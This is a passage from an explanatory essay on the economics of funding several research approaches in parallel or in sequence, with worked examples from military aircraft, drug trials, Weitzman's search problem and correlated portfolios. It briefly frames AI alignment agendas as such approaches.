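# Parallel research paths and diversity in research portfolios: the economics, and what it implies for AI alignment

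## What does it mean to fund several research paths at once?

When nobody knows which technical solution to a problem will work, a funder can back several at once. Economists call this a parallel strategy, and they have studied it since the 1950s, first for military aircraft and later for drug development and science grants. They study both how many solutions a single funder should pay for and whether researchers who pick their own projects spread out enough across different approaches.

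The usual example is a fighter aeroplane. Several manufacturers send an air force their designs, none of which has flown. The air force can pay for full development of the design that looks best on paper, or it can pay two or three companies to build a flying prototype each and choose after the tests. The US military has often done the second. According to the Harvard economist Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), it supported several designs on paper for what became the F-22 and F-35 fighters, then paid for two full-scale prototypes to compete.

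Each of those designs is an *approach*, or path, meaning one technical way of attacking a problem, which may succeed or fail. A funder can start several approaches at the same time, which is a *parallel strategy*, or try them in turn and stop at the first success, which is a *series strategy*. The set of approaches under way on a problem is a *research portfolio*, whether one funder pays for all of it or a whole field does. *Correlation* is how much two approaches tend to succeed or fail together. If two manufacturers plan their airframes around the same untested engine, both designs rest on the *shared assumption* that the engine will work, and both fail if it does not.

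A parallel strategy need not run to the end of a project. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes managers who keep two or more approaches going only until they can make a clear choice. Meanwhile, they get better information for that choice, keep their options open, and have a hedge if one approach turns out badly.

### Where the idea came from

Funders backed several research paths at once before economists had a theory of it. The wartime atomic bomb programme, for example, began with five ways of producing fissionable material. The theory came out of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California funded largely by the US Air Force until 1962. RAND specialised in systems analysis, calculating in advance the best mix of weapons for a given purpose. Its first large study covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers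 and bombs. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls the result a debacle. A few of RAND's economists came to doubt that any such calculation could allow for technical change. They had the same objection to the Air Force's fashion for ordering production tooling while an aircraft was still being designed. So they started a small project of case studies under the economist Burton Klein to find out how weapons development had gone in practice.

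*Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) drew on the histories of many of the postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems. Klein took the argument to *Fortune* magazine the same year, while Washington was still alarmed by the Soviet Sputnik satellites. He called for "more competition, duplication, and 'confusion'" in military research, when most people thought the answer to the Russians was tighter planning and less duplication between the armed services. Acquisition Talk's *Armen Alchian’s radical proposal for military R&D* (2020) reprints that line and traces the underlying worry to another economist, Armen Alchian, who had warned in 1953 against applying systems analysis to weapons that still needed a great deal of research.

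The fullest statement of the reasoning is Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), which contrasts building a bridge with developing a fighter plane. Bridge engineers know the site, the traffic and the stresses, and the finished bridge nearly always resembles the plan. Their problem is to make the best use of known alternatives. Fighter developers have to find good alternatives, and they learn what these are along the way. Klein examined six then-recent fighter projects. Four of the planes ended up with a different engine from the planned one, three had different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role, and another fighter had by then made it less important. Radar projects did no better, although the basic principles were well known. In ten of twelve programmes, spending after the first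 full-scale test was several times the spending before it.

But Klein did not think uncertainty alone justified parallel work. Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop and the developer learns nothing useful until all of it is spent. Then the funder may as well choose the design with the best estimate. A rich funder might still buy a second as insurance, but that reason was already familiar to economists. The case for parallel work is stronger if $15 or $20 million is enough to remove much of the doubt. Klein compared the funder's job then to solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply. He thought most development was like this. Serious trouble with a jet engine could appear after $150 million of spending, but testing a preliminary model, for perhaps $5 to $15 million, gave much better predictions than a design study could.

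The evidence that developers learn early was fair. Klein's group compared 35 forecasts of completion dates from eight missile programmes with the actual dates, and the errors shrank fairly steadily as work went on, though in one programme the forecasts at first got worse. A preliminary study of 71 cost estimates, from 22 aircraft and missiles, pointed the same way in nine of twelve comparisons, only some of them statistically significant. In a comment printed with Klein's chapter, Scherer, then working on weapons acquisition at Harvard, reasonably objected that a project has many unknowns and developers learn about each at a different rate. Klein also made a bolder claim, that the most successful developers started with loose plans and tried several approaches to hard problems. This rested on impressions from about fifty case studies, which he admitted he could not conduct as a statistical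 investigation. The group had also begun as sceptics of central planning, and Hounshell notes that all its case studies supported the view it was forming.

Richard Nelson, a colleague at RAND, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects to run and what the answer depends on. He found the case for parallel work clearest under three conditions:

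- the technical advance sought is large;
- there is considerable uncertainty about which alternative is the best to pursue;
- a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

The third condition varies most between fields. A funder with large ambitions and no idea which design to prefer still gains little from parallel work if a test costs nearly as much as the finished product. Klein gave two examples from missile development. Relative to the full cost of development, early tests of guidance systems were far cheaper than early tests of large solid-propellant engines, so a missile builder could more easily afford rival guidance systems than rival engines. Nelson also applied the idea beyond prototypes. According to RAND's summary, another version of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* extends the recommendation to developing several systems completely and then ordering production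 of the one with the best mix of performance and cost. The same logic applies, with all of development as the cheap early stage and production as the expensive late one.

Nelson published a more widely read version in 1961. It included his own fighter aircraft example, in which developing two prototypes was cheaper and faster than developing one. He also warned there, as Scherer quotes him, that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

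### Research portfolios and financial portfolios

The word "portfolio" comes from finance, and some people want to borrow finance's methods as well. In *Being right or fair*, Canton, an economist at the European Commission, argues that portfolio theory is a powerful tool for deciding which research to fund and regrets that funders do not use it. The Commission has been experimenting with a similar approach, according to Science|Business. Wallace and Rafols (2015) argue that applying the idea directly from finance, or from company laboratories, to public research is problematic. The disagreement matters because the reasons for spreading money differ between finance and public research.

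The first reason to fund several paths is financial. An investor collects the returns on everything in the portfolio, and *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a grant agency. In one example, the agency can afford two of three projects that share a goal. A and B use nearly the same method and have expected returns of 1.00 and 0.95. C uses a different method, and experts expect a return of only 0.70. If the agency ranks the projects individually, it chooses A and B. But the results of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 means they rise and fall in step, while B and C have a correlation of zero. Buzzacchi's figures imply that A and B together have an average return of 0.975, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.27. B and C have an average return of 0.825,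 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A cautious agency would choose B and C, but one that does not mind risk would choose A and B, because in this setting variety lowers the average return.

Now suppose that all the approaches aim at one result, and the funder needs it only once. For illustration, say there are two independent approaches, each with a 50% chance of success and a cost of one unit of money, and a success is worth 100. The research funder gets 100 if one or both succeed, whereas an investor who holds both adds the two payoffs together.

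| Outcome (each has a 25% chance) | Investor, one unit in each | Investor, both units in A | Funder, one unit in each | Funder, both units in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A succeeds | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Only B succeeds | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Neither succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **100** | **100** | **75** | **50** |

Spreading narrows the range of an investor's outcomes without changing the average, but it raises the funder's average from 50 to 75, since the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Even a funder who doesn't care about risk should therefore spread. The gain is 25 rather than 50 because both approaches work one time in four, and the second success is then *duplication*, effort that yields a result someone else would have supplied anyway.

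This calculation assumes that A and B succeed or fail independently, and that a second unit of money wouldn't improve A's chance of success. If A and B always succeeded or failed together, funding both would leave the chance of success at 50%, whereas if one worked exactly when the other failed, success would be certain. In reality, more money usually improves an approach's chances. With these numbers, the funder should concentrate on A only if doubling its budget raises its chance of success above 75%, which is possible if A badly needs equipment or staff.

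Whether only the best result counts depends on how broadly one defines the problem. An agency that funds fusion, wheat breeding and number theory benefits from the results of all three, as an investor would. Within fusion, a choice between magnetic and inertial methods looks more like the table's last two columns. Some cases fall in between. Scherer points out that most of his models treat one success as a near-perfect substitute for another, so testing stops at the first. He adds that the case for parallel work is stronger when a further success has some value of its own.

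Buzzacchi's model adds up returns, as an investor would, but he also gives an example of two projects pursuing the same result. The mathematicians John Nash and Ennio De Giorgi independently solved the same open problem at the same time, using different methods. Funding both would have reduced the risk of the problem staying unsolved. One of the two efforts turned out to be redundant, but no funder could have known in advance which one.

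Buzzacchi's own objections to the financial analogy are mostly different. An unattractive security falls in price until somebody wants to buy it, but a weak research proposal doesn't get cheaper. Good proposals are also in limited supply, so each extra project a funder takes on tends to lower the average quality. Research projects can't be sold and have no market price, before or after the work, so funders have to rely on experts' guesses about their value. Financial diversification works because unexpectedly good returns offset unexpectedly bad ones of about the same size. Much research produces nothing, with a rare large success, so there is little to offset, and funding more projects helps by giving more chances of such a success.

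Bardsley (1999), in *The optimal management of research portfolios*, raises a further objection, based on who bears the risk. In the standard theory of finance, the investor fears losses and the broker does not. The roles are reversed in public research, where the failure of one small project matters little to the government but a great deal to the scientist whose career depends on it. Managers also struggle to tell bad luck from lack of effort, because a project with a 10% chance of success was likely to fail anyway. Bardsley concludes that each laboratory should hold a varied set of projects, so that its scientists can bear stronger incentives, and that head office has no reason to want variety among the laboratories. The second conclusion assumes that the benefits of independent projects add up. If the laboratories are all pursuing one result, head office is in the position of the funder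 in the table and benefits from variety among them.

### One funder and many researchers

All of Nelson's calculations concern a single buyer, the Air Force, which pays for the prototypes, sees the test results and keeps whatever works. It can decline a promising design because it already has two like it. Such a funder has to decide how many approaches to start, which ones, and whether to run them at the same time or one after another.

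Most research has no such buyer. Buzzacchi argues that when the results are public, society has the same portfolio whether one agency funds both projects B and C or two agencies fund one each. But it does matter who chooses the projects, because scientists who pick their own problems consider their own chances of success and the credit they would get, and have no particular reason to care whether their approach fails under the same conditions as everyone else's. Scherer expects important problems to attract several investigators working in parallel, quite possibly as competitors, and adds that the resulting mix is not necessarily the best one. Economists judge such a mix against the choice of a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who picks the portfolio that is best for society.

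Both problems come up in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers work on different research agendas, each a line of work with a shared view of the problem and a shared method. An agenda can be treated as an approach in the sense above. Some funders can deliberately choose a portfolio of agendas, and some researchers choose their own agendas.

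## How many approaches should one funder try, and at once or in turn?

In the simplest model, a single funder chooses only how many approaches to try, and all of them start together. Each costs c and has probability p of working, independently of the others. One success is worth V, and further successes add nothing.

With n approaches, the chance that every one fails is (1−p)^n. The nth approach matters only if it works and the other n−1 fail, which has probability p·(1−p)^(n−1). Multiplying by V gives what the nth approach is worth on average, so the funder should keep adding approaches while

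V·p·(1−p)^(n−1) > c.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, uses this rule to set the number of approaches before he turns to their timing. Suppose, for illustration, that a success is worth 100 times the cost of one approach. If each approach has a 30% chance, the tenth adds an expected 100 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or about 1.2 times its cost. The eleventh adds 0.85 times its cost, so the funder stops at ten. Here is the same calculation for other odds.

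| Chance that each approach works | Approaches worth funding at once | Chance that at least one works | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 98% | 92c |
| 30% | 10 | 97% | 87c |
| 10% | 22 | 90% | 68c |
| 3% | 37 | 68% | 31c |
| 2% | 35 | 51% | 16c |
| 1% | 1, which only breaks even | 1% | 0 |

As p, the chance that each approach works, falls, a funder should try more approaches, but only up to a point. When p is low, an extra approach is more likely to be needed because the others have probably failed, but it is also less likely to work. With these numbers, the best number of approaches peaks at 37, when p is a little under 3%, and drops quickly as p falls further. Below 1%, even the first approach loses money on average.

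Scherer concluded in a 2011 paper that funders should run more paths when each path is less likely to succeed. That holds in most of his calculations when the prize is valuable. But when each path cost $1,000 and had a 1% chance of success, no plan he tried made a profit if a success brought in $7,500 a year or less.

The rule is also much more sensitive to its inputs when each approach is unlikely to succeed. If the prize doubles to 200c, the best number of approaches rises from six to seven when each has a 50% chance of success, but from one, which only breaks even, to 69 when each has a 1% chance. Few funders know the value of a result, or the odds of an unlikely one, to within a factor of two, so the rule is a poor guide to the exact number of approaches when that number is large.

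### Nelson's aircraft

Nelson's 1961 example adds time to the problem. An air force is choosing among untested fighter designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months to finish. If several prototypes turn out good, the air force picks one at random, and if none does, it finishes one of the poor ones.

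With one prototype, the average cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the average time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. With two prototypes built at the same time, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%. The average cost then falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the average time falls to 50.8 months.

Finishing a poor design costs $50 million more than finishing a good one. The second prototype makes a good design 24 percentage points more likely, which saves $12 million on average, and it costs $10 million. A third adds only 14.4 points and saves $7.2 million, so without counting delay the air force should stop at two. Nelson then supposed that each month of delay costs the air force $1 million. A good design is also ready 30 months sooner, so finding one is now worth $80 million. The basic rule applies with V = 80, p = 0.4 and c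 = 10, in millions of dollars. The third prototype is now worth $11.5 million, more than its $10 million cost, and the fourth only $6.9 million, so three is the best number.

Scherer recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisting at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. On Nelson's figures, this is true of going from one prototype to two, but each prototype after that saves time at additional cost.

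### Building the prototypes in turn

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared building one prototype only with building several at once. The air force could also build one, test it, and start a second only if the first turned out poor. Suppose it makes up to three attempts and finishes the third design whatever the tests show. It always builds the first prototype, builds the second 60% of the time and the third 36% of the time, so prototypes cost $19.6 million on average. The chance of finding a good design is 78.4%, the same as with three at once. The average total cost is $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel strategies, but the average time rises to 65.7 months.

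Which is better depends on the cost of delay. Three prototypes at once cost $10.4 million more than three in turn and finish 19.2 months sooner, so they are cheaper overall if a month of delay costs more than about $0.54 million. Two at once are cheaper than three in turn if delay costs more than about $0.51 million a month, and cheaper than three at once until it costs about $0.65 million. These thresholds slightly favor parallel work, because an air force in no great hurry would not stop after three attempts but would continue until it found a good design. That would cost $75 million on average and take 70 months, and parallel prototypes would be cheaper overall only if delay cost more than about $0.67 million a month.

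The air force can also combine the two methods. For example, it could build two prototypes at once, and two more only if both turn out poor. The table, calculated from Nelson's figures, compares this strategy with the others.

| Strategy | Average cost ($ million) | Average months | Total with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
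| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

Compared with building a single pair, being ready to build another saves $4.3 million and adds an average of about nine days. With Nelson's own figure for the cost of delay, it also beats his three at once. The second pair adds little to the average cost because the air force usually doesn't need it.

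Scherer had another objection, to the fixed monthly charge for delay. A funder does research to get benefits that arrive over many years, and finishing late means losing the benefits for the months in between. He would therefore choose the completion date T that makes this expression as large as possible:

∫ v(t)·e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

Here v(t) is the rate at which benefits arrive at time t, r is the interest rate, H is the last date the funder cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T. The funder should speed up the project until finishing one month sooner costs as much as that month's benefits are worth. It should run many approaches at once if a result would save a great deal every month, and try them in turn if the benefits are modest. RAND's summary of Nelson's 1959 study gives similar advice, adding that a funder in a hurry should spend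 faster on each project.

### Spreading the work over a few rounds

When a funder tries approaches in turn, the next one is worth trying whenever p·V is greater than c, however many have failed. The money already spent is gone, and no other approach is running that could make the next one's success redundant. On average the funder pays for 1/p approaches, including the one that works. With V at 100c and odds of 10%, that is ten approaches and an average gain of 90c, against 68c for the best parallel plan. At 2% the gains are 50c and 16c. Running approaches in parallel therefore loses more of the gain when the odds are poor, about two-thirds at 2% against a quarter at 10%. The comparison leaves out any loss from delay, and at 2% trying approaches in turn takes 50 rounds on average.

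Scherer's 1966 paper examined plans between running every approach at once and running them one at a time. Splitting a fixed number of approaches over more rounds lowers the average cost, though by less with each extra round. For 60 approaches with a 5% chance of success each, enough for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, Scherer calculated that the cheapest way to spread them over six rounds was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The larger rounds come last because an early success would make them unnecessary. But this plan cost only 3.3% less than running ten in every round, so a funder loses little by splitting the approaches equally.

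Scherer also let the number of approaches and the number of rounds vary together. Each approach cost $1,000, the interest rate was 6%, and benefits continued to year 25. The more a success was worth each year, the more approaches were worth running in each round. Expected profit depended heavily on the number of approaches per round, but changed little when more or fewer rounds of the same size were planned. Scherer explains that later rounds may never happen, and that a funder can choose a sensible number for this year and reconsider next year with new information. *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011) summarises the results for running all approaches at once. When each approach had a 20% chance of success, roughly that of a drug entering clinical trials, 10 to 20 were worth funding. At 1%, it could be as many as 200, if there were enough promising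 candidates and a success was valuable enough.

Scherer later returned to the 1% case, which he compares to testing compounds in animals before any human trial. He calculated the most profitable number of trials when the funder could spread them over one, two, three or four years. The table shows his results for a success worth $25,000 a year. The profits in the last column were recalculated from his formula.

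| Years of trials | Trials planned in all | Chance of success | Average years to finish | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 | $88,000 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 | $118,000 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 | $131,000 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 | $139,000 |

The basic rule also gives 108 for the first row if V is $296,000, the present value of $25,000 a year from year 2 to year 25. Allowing a second year adds about $30,000 to the profit, and the third and fourth years together add about $20,000. With more years, the funder plans more trials in total but fewer per year, and it can often cancel the remaining trials after an early success. All of these gains come from stopping after a success, because Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from failures.

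### When successes differ in value

The analysis so far assumes that all successes are equally valuable. Scherer's last model drops that assumption. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff's *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000) found that the top tenth of inventions and other innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns in each sample. With returns this skewed, a funder cannot stop at the first success, because it is probably one of the small ones.

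Scherer treated each research project as a dart thrown at a board with 100 cells. Each cell held a payoff drawn at random from a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. A dart was equally likely to hit any cell, and hitting a cell twice added nothing. He ran 40 experiments with a new board each time, varying the number of darts from 5 to 100 and the cost of a dart from zero to $12,000. The best cell on a board was worth $334,532 on average, but this ranged from $58,010 on one board to $1,065,124 on another.

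A funder with perfect aim would throw one dart at every cell worth more than a dart costs. This takes 29 throws on average at $4,000 a dart and 22 at $6,000. At those prices, a funder who can't aim should throw many more. At $4,000 or less, profits were still rising at 100 darts, even though about 36 of the 100 landed on cells already hit. At $6,000 the best number was 50, with an average profit of $149,829. At $8,000 it was 20, with an average profit of $80,650, compared with $62,979 for 40 darts.

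The broad pattern is believable, because cheap trials make it worthwhile to look for the rare large payoff. The exact numbers are not reliable, because forty boards are too few when a single cell can be worth a million dollars. At $6,000 a dart, profits peaked at 20 darts and again at 50, and Scherer attributes the peak at 20 to luck in those throws. When the cost of a dart approaches the average payoff, he says only that the best number lies between 15 and 40. A real funder has only one board, and Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large number of projects can't remove most of this variability. They recommend judging a technology programme by its few big successes rather than by how many projects failed.

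The model also assumes that the darts land independently. Scherer notes that an organisation that favours certain broad technical approaches would hit the same cells more often and earn less from the same number of throws.

### Which approach to try first

A funder who tries approaches one at a time has to choose their order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for approaches that differ in cost, odds, payoff and duration. He described it as a search by Pandora through a set of closed boxes. She can pay to open a box and see what it contains, and when she stops she keeps only the best thing she has found. Computer scientists still work on it as Pandora's problem.

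Weitzman's solution gives each box a number, its reservation price. If Pandora already holds a prize worth z, opening another box is worthwhile when z is small but not when z is large enough. The box's reservation price is the z at which she is indifferent. Ignoring interest, this is the z at which the cost of opening the box equals the average amount by which its contents exceed z, counting zero when they fall short. Pandora should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop as soon as she holds a prize worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed. Each box's reservation price depends only on that box, so a funder can assess the approaches one at a time.

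An approach that costs c and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. If all the approaches aim at the same result, R is the same for each, and the order depends only on the chance of success per dollar. Suppose one approach costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of success, while another costs $5 million and has a 30% chance. The cheaper one offers ten percentage points per million dollars and the other offers six, so the funder should try the cheaper one first, although it is less likely to work.

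If the payoffs differ, the best order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two technologies to investigate, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

- Alpha costs 15 and takes one period. It saves the company either 100 or 55, with equal chances.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing.

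Alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer than omega, and its average payoff is higher. If the company could investigate only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But when it can investigate both, it should start with omega, which has the higher reservation price (about 58, compared with 56 for alpha). Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

Starting with omega is better because of what the company can do after each result. If omega pays 240, the company stops and saves the cost of alpha. If omega fails, the company has lost only the cost of trying it and can go on to alpha. If the company starts with alpha, it stops half the time, because omega is not worth trying once it holds 100. It therefore misses the 240 in half of the cases where omega would have paid. When alpha pays only 55, trying omega is worth 56, so the company gains very little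 by going on. The best order therefore depends on how good an approach's best outcomes are, and hardly at all on how bad its worst ones are. Weitzman concludes that low-probability, high-payoff options are prime candidates for early investigation, though the gain in this example is less than 1%.

The result also depends on the company being able to fund another project after the first. If it can afford only one, alpha is the right choice, and Weitzman pointed out that his rule does not help a funder who can open only some of the boxes. He listed other features of real research that he had left out, including running several projects at once, abandoning one halfway, and learning from one project about another. He thought something like his rule would still hold with these complications, but admitted "perhaps it is wishful thinking".

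A more practical difficulty is that the estimates behind the ranking may be wrong. In 1714 Isaac Newton gave the British Parliament a list of possible ways to find a ship's longitude, and according to Comanor and Scherer, the method he considered least promising eventually won the prize. A funder who trusted Newton's ranking and tried the methods in turn would have reached the winner last. A parallel strategy depends less on the ranking, because the order doesn't matter if the funder starts all the approaches together.

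### Learning and deadlines

In the models above, trying approaches in turn saves money because the funder can stop after a success. It also helps if researchers learn something from a failure that improves the next attempt. Running everything at once gives up this learning, but a funder with little time left can't work in turn. A funder might, for instance, have two approaches that each cost 1 and have a 30% chance of success, with a success worth 10.

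| Plan | Chance of success | Average cost | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 51% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| In turn, learning nothing from failure | 51% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| In turn, with failure raising the next approach's chance to 50% | 65% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Deadline after one round, one approach | 30% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Trying two approaches in turn is slightly better than trying both at once if the funder learns nothing from the first that helps with the second, and much better if it does. But if the result is worthless after one round, the funder can only choose between trying one approach and trying two at once, and two at once is clearly better.

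Scherer also considered whether parallel teams might learn from one another, share equipment too expensive for a single project to justify, or work harder because they have rivals. He thought that learning from earlier attempts was probably more effective than learning between parallel teams, and that competition motivates people most when there are few competitors. He acknowledged that there was little evidence on these questions.

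Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how many candidates to test in each round when researchers learn by elimination. They assume that exactly one of N candidates is right and that a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the right one, so each failure makes every remaining candidate more likely. Each test costs c, and each round causes a delay that costs d. The best number of rounds is close to the square root of 2cN/d, and the funder should test the most likely candidates first.

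Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, each test costs 1 and each round of delay costs 10. Their formula gives four batches, of 40, 30, 20 and 10, with an average total cost of 85. Testing all 100 at once would cost 110, and testing them one at a time would cost about 555 on average, nearly all of it from delay. If a round of delay cost only 1, the best plan would have about 14 smaller batches.

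This explains why cheaper technology can push research towards either parallel or sequential testing. Drug companies used to make and test perhaps 5 to 10 compounds in a round, but moved to batches of hundreds or thousands when automation made each test far cheaper. In the car industry, computer simulation cut the waiting time for a test to almost nothing, which favours running small batches in quick succession and learning from each before starting the next. Loch and colleagues warn managers against looking only at the lower price of a test. They also find that unreliable tests strengthen the case for parallel work, because researchers learn less from each result.

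In the Loch model one candidate is bound to be right, so a failure makes the rest more promising. But if the approaches share an assumption, a failure may make all of them less promising. Weitzman suspected that, other things being equal, the funder should then start with a box whose contents reveal the most about the others, but he could not turn this into a simple rule. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best order for a large class of learning rules.

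As a deadline gets closer, a funder should run more approaches in parallel. Take the basic case again, with V at 100c and a 10% chance for each approach, and suppose that a success is worth the same at any time up to the deadline and nothing after it. In the last round the funder should run 22 approaches, as in the opening table. One round earlier, a success gains the funder only 32c, because failure would still leave it a last round worth 68c on average, and the same rule gives 11 approaches. By the same reasoning, a funder with four rounds left should run 6, then 8, then 11, then 22, stopping at the first success. Its average gain is 85c, compared with 68c for a funder with one round and 79c for a funder with two. As in Scherer's calculations, adding a second round raises the average gain by more than adding all the later ones.

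This countdown is simple only because the approaches are identical and share one deadline. In *Pandora's problem with deadlines*, each box has its own closing date. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives a method guaranteed to earn at least half as much as the best possible strategy, up from a previous guarantee of about a quarter. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) lets the searcher open several boxes at once, up to a fixed number, with a set-up charge for each batch. These variants fit a funder who has to choose both an order and a batch size better than Weitzman's original does.

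## How much is lost when approaches share a weakness?

The rule for how many approaches to start at once assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, called that assumption unsatisfactory in earlier models, and they also objected to the opposite extreme, in which all the approaches succeed or fail together. Most real portfolios lie between these extremes.

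A simple model covers the middle ground. Suppose n approaches form a family that rests on one shared assumption, which is true with probability s. If it is true, each approach works with probability r, independently of the rest. If it is false, none of them works. Each approach then has a chance of s·r when judged alone, and the chance that at least one works is

s·(1 − (1−r)^n).

This never exceeds s, however many approaches the funder adds.

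Suppose, again for illustration, that ten approaches each have a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If they form one family with s = 0.5 and r = 0.2, each still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works falls to 45%. On average one approach works in either case. In the family, though, half of the time the shared assumption fails and no approach can work, and the other half of the time two work on average, when the funder needs only one. Splitting the ten into two families of five with independent assumptions raises the chance of at least one success to 56%, and five families of two would raise it to 63%.

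The correlation between any two members of a family is r(1−s)/(1−s·r), which is 0.11 here. Dasgupta and Maskin's table of outcomes for two projects implies that, if both have chance p and their correlation is ρ, the second raises the chance of success by (1−ρ)·p·(1−p). The correlation hardly matters for a pair, since the second approach adds 8 percentage points instead of the 9 it would add if the two were independent. With ten approaches, the same correlation lowers the chance of success by 20 points, because each new approach shares its weakness with all the earlier ones. The next table keeps every approach's own chance at 10% and varies how doubtful the shared assumption is.

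| Chance that the shared assumption is true (s) | Chance of each approach if it is true (r) | Correlation between two approaches | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.01 | 62% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.03 | 59% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.11 | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

A shared weakness also changes the best number of approaches. If a success is again worth 100 times the cost c of one approach, a funder should start 22 independent approaches but only 11 from the family with s = 0.5, and the average gain falls from 68c to about 35c. If a second, independent family of the same kind is available, the best plan is to start eight approaches from each, for an average gain of about 50c.

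### What one more approach is worth

An eleventh member of the family adds s·r·(1−r)^10, or 1.1 percentage points, to the chance of success. An independent approach from outside the family, with a chance q of working, adds q times the probability that the first ten all fail, which is 55%. So the outsider adds more as soon as q is above about 1.9%, even though the eleventh insider has a 10% chance of working when judged alone. In general, after n approaches from one family, the outsider is the better choice when

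q > s·r·(1−r)^n / (1 − s + s·(1−r)^n).

The right-hand side is the chance that the next insider would work if the n before it had all failed. Ten failures would lower the chance that the shared assumption is true from 50% to 9.7%. An insider works a fifth of the time when the assumption is true, so the next one would have a 1.9% chance of working. Those failures would not lower the outsider's chance.

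| Approaches already in the family | Chance that at least one works | Points added by one more insider | Chance an outsider needs to add as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.0 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 6.4 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 34% | 3.3 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.1 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 49% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

After ten approaches that share a weakness, adding one that doesn't share it but has the same 10% chance of success would raise the chance that at least one works by 5.5 percentage points. That is about five times as much as adding another approach with the shared weakness.

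A funder who tries approaches in turn faces the same problem. If the approaches are independent, failures are no reason to stop. In this family, though, with a success worth 100c, the funder should give up after 14 failures, because by then the assumption is probably false and the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. The funder should also consider testing the assumption directly. Knowing in advance whether it is true would be worth up to about 6c to a funder who would otherwise start 11 approaches at once.

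The case for the outsider depends on s being well below 1. If s is 80% and each insider still has a 10% chance of success, the outsider needs a 6.4% chance to be a better addition than an eleventh insider. If s is 90%, it needs 8.2%, so a funder that is nearly sure of the shared assumption may as well pick whichever approach looks best.

The outsider also has to be independent, which is harder to check. Suppose it looks different and has a 3% chance of working. If it is independent, it adds 1.7 points. If it rests on the same assumption as the family, it adds only 0.3, less than another insider would. The funder should choose it only if the chance that it is independent is above about 56%.

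Dasgupta and Maskin assume that more unusual projects cost more. If the outsider costs twice as much as an insider, the same money would fund an eleventh and a twelfth insider, so the outsider needs a 3.5% chance of success to match them.

### Layers of shared risk in Covid-19 vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) used a model of this kind, with several layers of shared assumptions, to help governments decide how large and how varied a set of vaccines to order before the trials were over. In the model, a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels: vaccines against this virus in general, the platform (the broad technology, such as inactivated virus or RNA), the subcategory within the platform, and the individual vaccine.

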